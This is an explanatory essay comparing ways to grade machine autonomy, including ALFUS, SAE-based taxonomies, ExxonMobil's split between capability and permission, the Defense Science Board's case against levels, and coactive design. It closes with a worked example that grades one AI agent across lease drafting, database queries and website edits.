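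People who work together to buy, build and regulate machines need shared terms. In 2003, staff from more than 20 US government organizations met at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to compare how they described crewless vehicles in the air, on the ground and at sea. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) reports that military users had struggled for years to find a common way to state their requirements. Without agreed terms, two suppliers could correctly fill an officer's order for a "semi-autonomous" vehicle with very different machines.

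Common levels could also simplify the law. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, an online reference page, notes that different regulations might apply at different levels. If each agency wrote its own levels, a delivery robot's legal status could change when it went from the street into a hospital.

A newer argument for a common scale is that general-purpose AI agents work across domains. One agent may draft a contract and then repair a database, and a scale for legal software covers only the first task.

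The case for separate scales is that fields differ in ways that affect the levels themselves. In air traffic control, people on the ground keep aircraft apart. As traffic grows, some of this job could pass to software, and some to pilots and airlines. *A Framework for Assessment of Autonomy Challenges in Air Traffic Management* (Idris, Dao and colleagues) therefore uses one four-step scale for the machine's share of a function and another for how far control has moved from the central authority to the aircraft and their operators, giving 16 combinations. A common scale that measures only how work is divided between people and machines would record no change if pilots took over the job from controllers, although responsibility for avoiding collisions would have moved.

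Hazards and fallback also differ across domains. A faulty car can pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, and a program that has emailed a confidential file can't get it back. The phrase "reaches a safe state" could cover both the car and the aircraft, but it wouldn't help an inspector decide what to test in either.

A supporter of common levels can answer that people could record many of these differences beside the level. In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) point out that two cars can both be at SAE's Level 4 even if only one can drive at night. They keep the SAE levels, which they consider an established measure of responsibility and essential for the law, and add a short code for operating conditions. A code could show that a Level 4 system is for US highways in any traffic, by day or night, on dry or wet roads, at up to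 60 kilometers per hour. They also add a score for technical readiness to distinguish research prototypes from cars in regular service.

The code works because all the systems are road vehicles. Road types and speed limits can't describe the conditions in which an agent drafts contracts, so even a common level needs a different list of conditions in each field. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Common levels are needed to count or compare systems across fields, but anyone writing safety rules for one field needs that field's details. Problems arise when an inspector uses a level meant for counting to decide what a machine may do.

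### ALFUS: a generic framework with program-specific versions

The NIST meeting led to Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework meant to serve both needs. A working group developed it over 17 workshops between 2003 and 2007. Each program was supposed to derive its own version from the generic one. *Terminology for Specifying the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (Huang, 2004) gave generic definitions for air, ground and water vehicles, then added specific ones for Future Combat Systems, a US Army program with a large family of robots.

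ALFUS grades a system on three axes:

- Mission complexity covers matters such as time limits, precision and cooperation with other machines.
- Environmental complexity covers matters such as terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference.
- Human independence is the extent to which the system does its own sensing, planning, deciding and acting.

Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to explain why one axis isn't enough. It runs a wash cycle without human help, but people wouldn't consider it highly autonomous, because its task is simple and nothing unexpected happens inside the drum. In ALFUS, "level of autonomy" refers only to human independence, and the other two axes provide context.

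A summary table in the framework grades human independence from 0 to 10:

| Score | What the person does | Share of time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controls the system remotely | All of it |
| 1–3 | Makes decisions and sets waypoints | 66–95% |
| 4–6 | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals | 36–65% |
| 7–9 | Sets strategic goals and receives information | 6–35% |
| 10 | Almost nothing | Close to zero |

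The time an operator spends is only a rough guide to human involvement, because approving a controlled explosion can take five seconds and still be the most important decision of the mission.

The three scores lose most of their meaning if someone adds them up. Huang and colleagues give three possible designs:

| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
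| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

The second design does a simple job with little help, while the third does a complicated job in easy surroundings. A rescue team searching a collapsed building couldn't swap one for the other. Huang and colleagues left open whether the total is useful and thought a single index was probably too simple.

ALFUS gives programs a lot of freedom to adapt its generic levels. At the "shared" level, the person and the machine contribute about equally. That could mean each does between 45% and 55% of the work, but a program may choose another range. Programs may also add levels, and ALFUS offers sample sets of 8 and 11. This freedom helps ALFUS fit different work but makes programs harder to compare, because two programs can both report "shared" control while dividing the work differently.

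The ALFUS working group also hadn't decided how to combine the levels for a vehicle's many tasks into one level for the whole vehicle. Averaging them might require an analysis of every mission in every environment, which Huang and colleagues expected to take an enormous amount of effort. They listed easy-to-use scales for the individual measurements as a high priority for later work. Anyone who adopts ALFUS therefore gets a good list of things to grade, but still has to work out much of the grading method.

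### What a crosswalk loses

Organizations that already have separate scales can connect them with a crosswalk, a table that matches the levels of one scale with those of another. ALFUS provides a useful test case, because its generic reference scale and the Army program's scale both have five levels. Judging by their names, they match like this:

| Generic level | Army program's level |
|---|---|
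| Remote control or teleoperation | Remote control; teleoperation |
| Human lead | Human directed |
| Shared | No clear match |
| System lead | Human aided |
| Fully autonomous | Autonomous |

Matching the scales by number would be an easy mistake, because the third level from the bottom is "shared" on the generic scale but "human directed" on the Army's. The same mistake is possible with cars and medical robots, because Level 4 has the same name on both scales but requires different amounts of supervision.

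Even a careful match between scales loses information. Suppose the Army has 30 robots that soldiers steer by watching them directly and 10 that they steer through the robots' cameras. All 40 are at the lowest level of the generic scale. If the Army replaces the 30 with camera-equipped models, the large change on its own scale doesn't appear on the generic one. A reader also cannot tell from the generic figure how many robots have cameras.

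The generic scale's "shared" level has no matching Army grade. An analyst who assigns one anyway has to round the system up or down, and two analysts may choose differently. A crosswalk between the scales would be more accurate if it left that cell empty.

A crosswalk is therefore safest when it converts only from detailed grades to broad ones and is published with the original grades. Its developers should match levels by their definitions rather than their numbers, and mark every place where levels merge. They can also check the crosswalk by having raters grade a sample of systems directly on the common scale and comparing those grades with the converted ones.

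### Separating capability from permission

A company can also use common scales for every system it runs and let domain experts decide which level to allow. The ExxonMobil framework works this way, with capability levels C1 to C5 and allowed levels A1 to A5. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems ExxonMobil has deployed.

One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its individual components are at C3, but together they can find a gap, work out the cause and start a repair, so the whole system is at C4. The company lets it operate only at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use.

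The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. It is at C3, but the company restricts it to giving advice, which is A2. A sizing mistake is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well, and choosing the right size often takes an engineer's judgment.

If the company had only one scale, its reviewers would have to decide whether to put the repair system at level 4, based on what it can do, or at level 3, based on what it does. With two scales, they can lower its permission to A2 without assessing its capability again. A buyer or regulator can also see whether a limit is technical or a matter of policy, which matters because a manager can remove a policy limit by changing a setting.

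The rule that capability caps permission works poorly for simple software. A spam filter does little more than recognize patterns, so it would be rated C1 and allowed to act only when a person calls on it. Yet people safely let filters sort their mail unattended, because the job is narrow and a misplaced message is usually easy to find. The framework is better suited to agents that plan their own work.

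Zheng and colleagues still plan to study how judgments about levels vary across applications. Their two cases show that reviewers can use the framework in very different fields, but they don't show that two reviewers would allow the same level.

### The option of having no levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a group of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, recommended giving up autonomy levels altogether. Murphy, who co-chaired the task force, words the advice as "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" in the briefing *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*.

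The task force had seen the armed services, and even groups within one service, spend a lot of time and money on competing definitions. Its deeper objection was that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. Developers built whatever functions the next level required instead of asking which combination of people and machines would do the job best. The resulting systems were brittle and needed extra staff when conditions changed.

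The task force also argued that one vehicle can be at several levels at the same time. For example, a drone might fly between waypoints by itself while an analyst searches its video by eye and software suggests a new route. The task force said that all autonomous systems have some human supervision and that none is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. It thought that talk of rising levels encouraged fears of machines acting without limits.

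In place of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system from three viewpoints:

1. Who does what. For each function, such as watching for faults or changing the plan, designers decide whether a person or the computer is responsible. They do this for everyone from the drone's pilot to the mission commander.
2. When they do it. The division of work may change between takeoff, the main part of the mission and landing.
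3. What the design gives up. For example, software that finds the best route in expected conditions may cope badly with surprises.

The last viewpoint came partly from experience with drones. The services had expected to run 20 drone patrols, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and supporting a single combat air patrol could take 170 people. A high autonomy level for the aircraft would not have shown how many people were needed to support it.

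In Murphy's civilian example, the response to the collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartment building in Surfside, Florida, autonomy level would have been a poor guide to which drone was most useful. Response teams made about 600 drone flights there. Of the four main uses, only mapping involved autonomous flight, and people then had to process the images by hand, which was harder than the flying. The teams chose drones that were reliable and easy to carry, operate and recharge over the one with the most advanced obstacle avoidance.

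These are good reasons not to use levels as development targets, but weaker reasons not to use them as descriptions. The board says that Sheridan's levels began as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given moment, and blames later readers for turning them into a roadmap. Its own framework, offered as a starting point, helps someone design a drone but would be cumbersome for comparing 30 products.

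eVTOL News, a trade publication on electric aircraft, rejects levels for a different reason. It argues that a person or machine either performs a task autonomously or has supervision, with nothing in between. That may be the tidiest use of the word "autonomous". But an employer would still need to distinguish a supervisor who approves every action from one who watches with a hand near the off switch, because the two jobs need different numbers of staff.

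### Coactive design

The board's advice prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, in which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues write about common misconceptions. David Woods, a co-author, had served on the task force. The other three had already helped develop coactive design, an alternative to levels, so these critics aren't fully independent of each other.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing teams of people and machines, largely because they neglect how team members depend on each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned this criticism into a method.

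Designers break an activity into small steps and list what each step requires. For every step, they ask who could perform it, how reliably, and who else could help. Some help is necessary, as when a robot can't open a door. Other help, such as a warning about an obstacle, is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle optional help.

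The designers then choose which kinds of help to support, and they give the person and the machine what they need to provide it. Each must be able to see relevant parts of what the other is doing (observability), anticipate what the other will do next (predictability) and influence the other's actions (directability).

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. One of the tasks was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. A simplified analysis of picking up the hose looks like this:

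| Step | Robot | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its balance while walking | Can do it | Can't help much, because of a half-second delay |
| Recognize the hose | Can't do it | Can do it easily |
| Position the hand | Sometimes fails | Sometimes fails, but can correct the robot |
| Check the grip | Can't do it | Can do it, with a suitable view |

The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. The playback gave the operator no chance to check the grip, and it failed repeatedly. The designers then let the operator preview each action and change, repeat or skip it. In five hose runs, the operator used 50 of these recordings and did not intervene in half of them. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

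The first version would rank higher on most autonomy scales because it needed less from the operator, even though it was the worse design. This illustrates the Defense Science Board's complaint.

Johnson and colleagues' team finished first of 26 qualifying teams, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The result is encouraging for coactive design, but the team may also have had better programmers or a better walking algorithm, and nobody ran the same robot with and without the method. Coactive design also takes more work than assigning a level, because each table describes one activity for one team, and a designer who moves from hoses to ladders has to make another.

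### Levels as a shorthand

The best defense of levels is that people often need a short description and can look up the details later. A general deciding whether to fund a robot, for example, doesn't need to know who checks its grip on a hose. The ALFUS group wanted simple levels for explaining requirements to decision makers, and separate, detailed measurements for engineers and testers.

Critics are right that a whole system rarely has one level of autonomy, but a shorthand scale can rate each function separately. Endsley does this for functions such as guidance and targeting, and lets each level change as needs change. Her *From Here to Autonomy* also treats levels as only one part of designing how people and automation interact. Other parts include adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes with the situation, and the amount of detail in a person's instructions.

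Levels are useful for narrowing the choice, as long as the details behind them exist and people consult those details before making important decisions.

### Five questions for choosing

Someone who has to choose can work through five questions:

1. What will people use the grade for? A common scale suits inventories and comparisons, and domain scales suit rules and approvals. For designing how people and a machine work together, an analysis like coactive design is more useful than either.
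2. What will receive the grade? It could be a product, a function, a task or a deployment. If one product does several jobs, grade each job.
3. How many domains are involved? One domain seldom needs a common scale unless outsiders want comparisons. Several domains usually need both a common scale and domain scales.
4. How good are the available source schemes? A good one has levels that raters can check, states operating conditions and fallback, and has some evidence of agreement between raters. The evidence so far suggests that few schemes have all of these, so a designer may need to combine parts of several.
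5. What would a wrong grade cost? If little, a rough common grade is enough. If a lot, the organization should use domain grades, record capability and permission separately, and have a second person check the result.

### One agent in three domains

A company that rents out warehouses might use one agent to draft leases, answer managers' questions by querying the tenant database, and edit the code of the booking website.

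The company's directors want a list of everything AI does in the business, and its department heads need to decide which actions require approval. The agent does three different jobs, so each job gets its own grade. The directors need a common scale for their list, and Feng and colleagues' user roles are adequate for this. Each department needs a domain scale for approvals.

The existing domain schemes aren't much help. Eliot's legal levels omit the fallback, the data agent levels mix supervision with invention, and the software engineering levels grade how broad an instruction is instead of who checks the result. The company therefore writes three short scales of its own, based on the furthest step the agent may take without a person:

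| Job | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | Suggests clauses | Drafts a lease for a lawyer to read in full | Sends standard leases without review |
| Database | Writes queries for staff to run | Runs queries that only read records | Changes records |
| Website | Suggests edits | Edits a separate copy of the code | Changes the live site |

The agent's current grades are:

| Job | Current arrangement | Common grade | Domain grade |
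|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | A lawyer approves or rejects each finished draft | Level 4, user as approver | Middle |
| Database | The agent reads records without asking | Level 5, user as observer | Middle |
| Website | The agent releases small fixes, but an engineer approves changes to payments | Level 4, user as approver | High |

The lease work and the website work have the same common grade, although the agent can change the live website but can't send a lease. The database work has the highest common grade, so a director who saw only that column might start by adding approvals there.

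The cost of a wrong grade supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the agent drafts 400 leases a year and a lawyer reviews each for $100, or $40,000 in total. If one draft in 100 contains a mistake that would cost $150,000, unreviewed leases would lose the company $600,000 a year, so review would pay for itself even if the lawyer caught only half the mistakes. The agent also runs 50,000 queries a year, and approving them at $2 each would cost $100,000. If one query in 100 is wrong and wastes $20 of a manager's time, the total loss is only $10,000. The company should keep the lawyer and let the agent read records without approval, provided it can see only records that the manager asking could open.

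The difference between the scales matters more when the company changes what the agent may do. If the company let the agent correct tenants' records without asking, the common grade would stay at Level 5 while the domain grade would rise from middle to high. The directors' list would not change, even though the agent could now overwrite a tenant's bank details. If the company instead made managers approve every query, the common grade would fall to Level 1, but the domain grade would stay at middle because the agent would still only read records. No crosswalk could convert one grade into the other, so the company has to record both.

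Grading the jobs separately can also miss errors that carry over from one job to the next. The agent might retrieve last year's rent from the database and put it into a new lease. The lawyer would see a plausible figure in a well-written draft and approve it. The company should therefore also assess the jobs as one process, as ExxonMobil does with its repair system. The agent should show which record each figure came from, so that the lawyer can check the rent before approving the lease.
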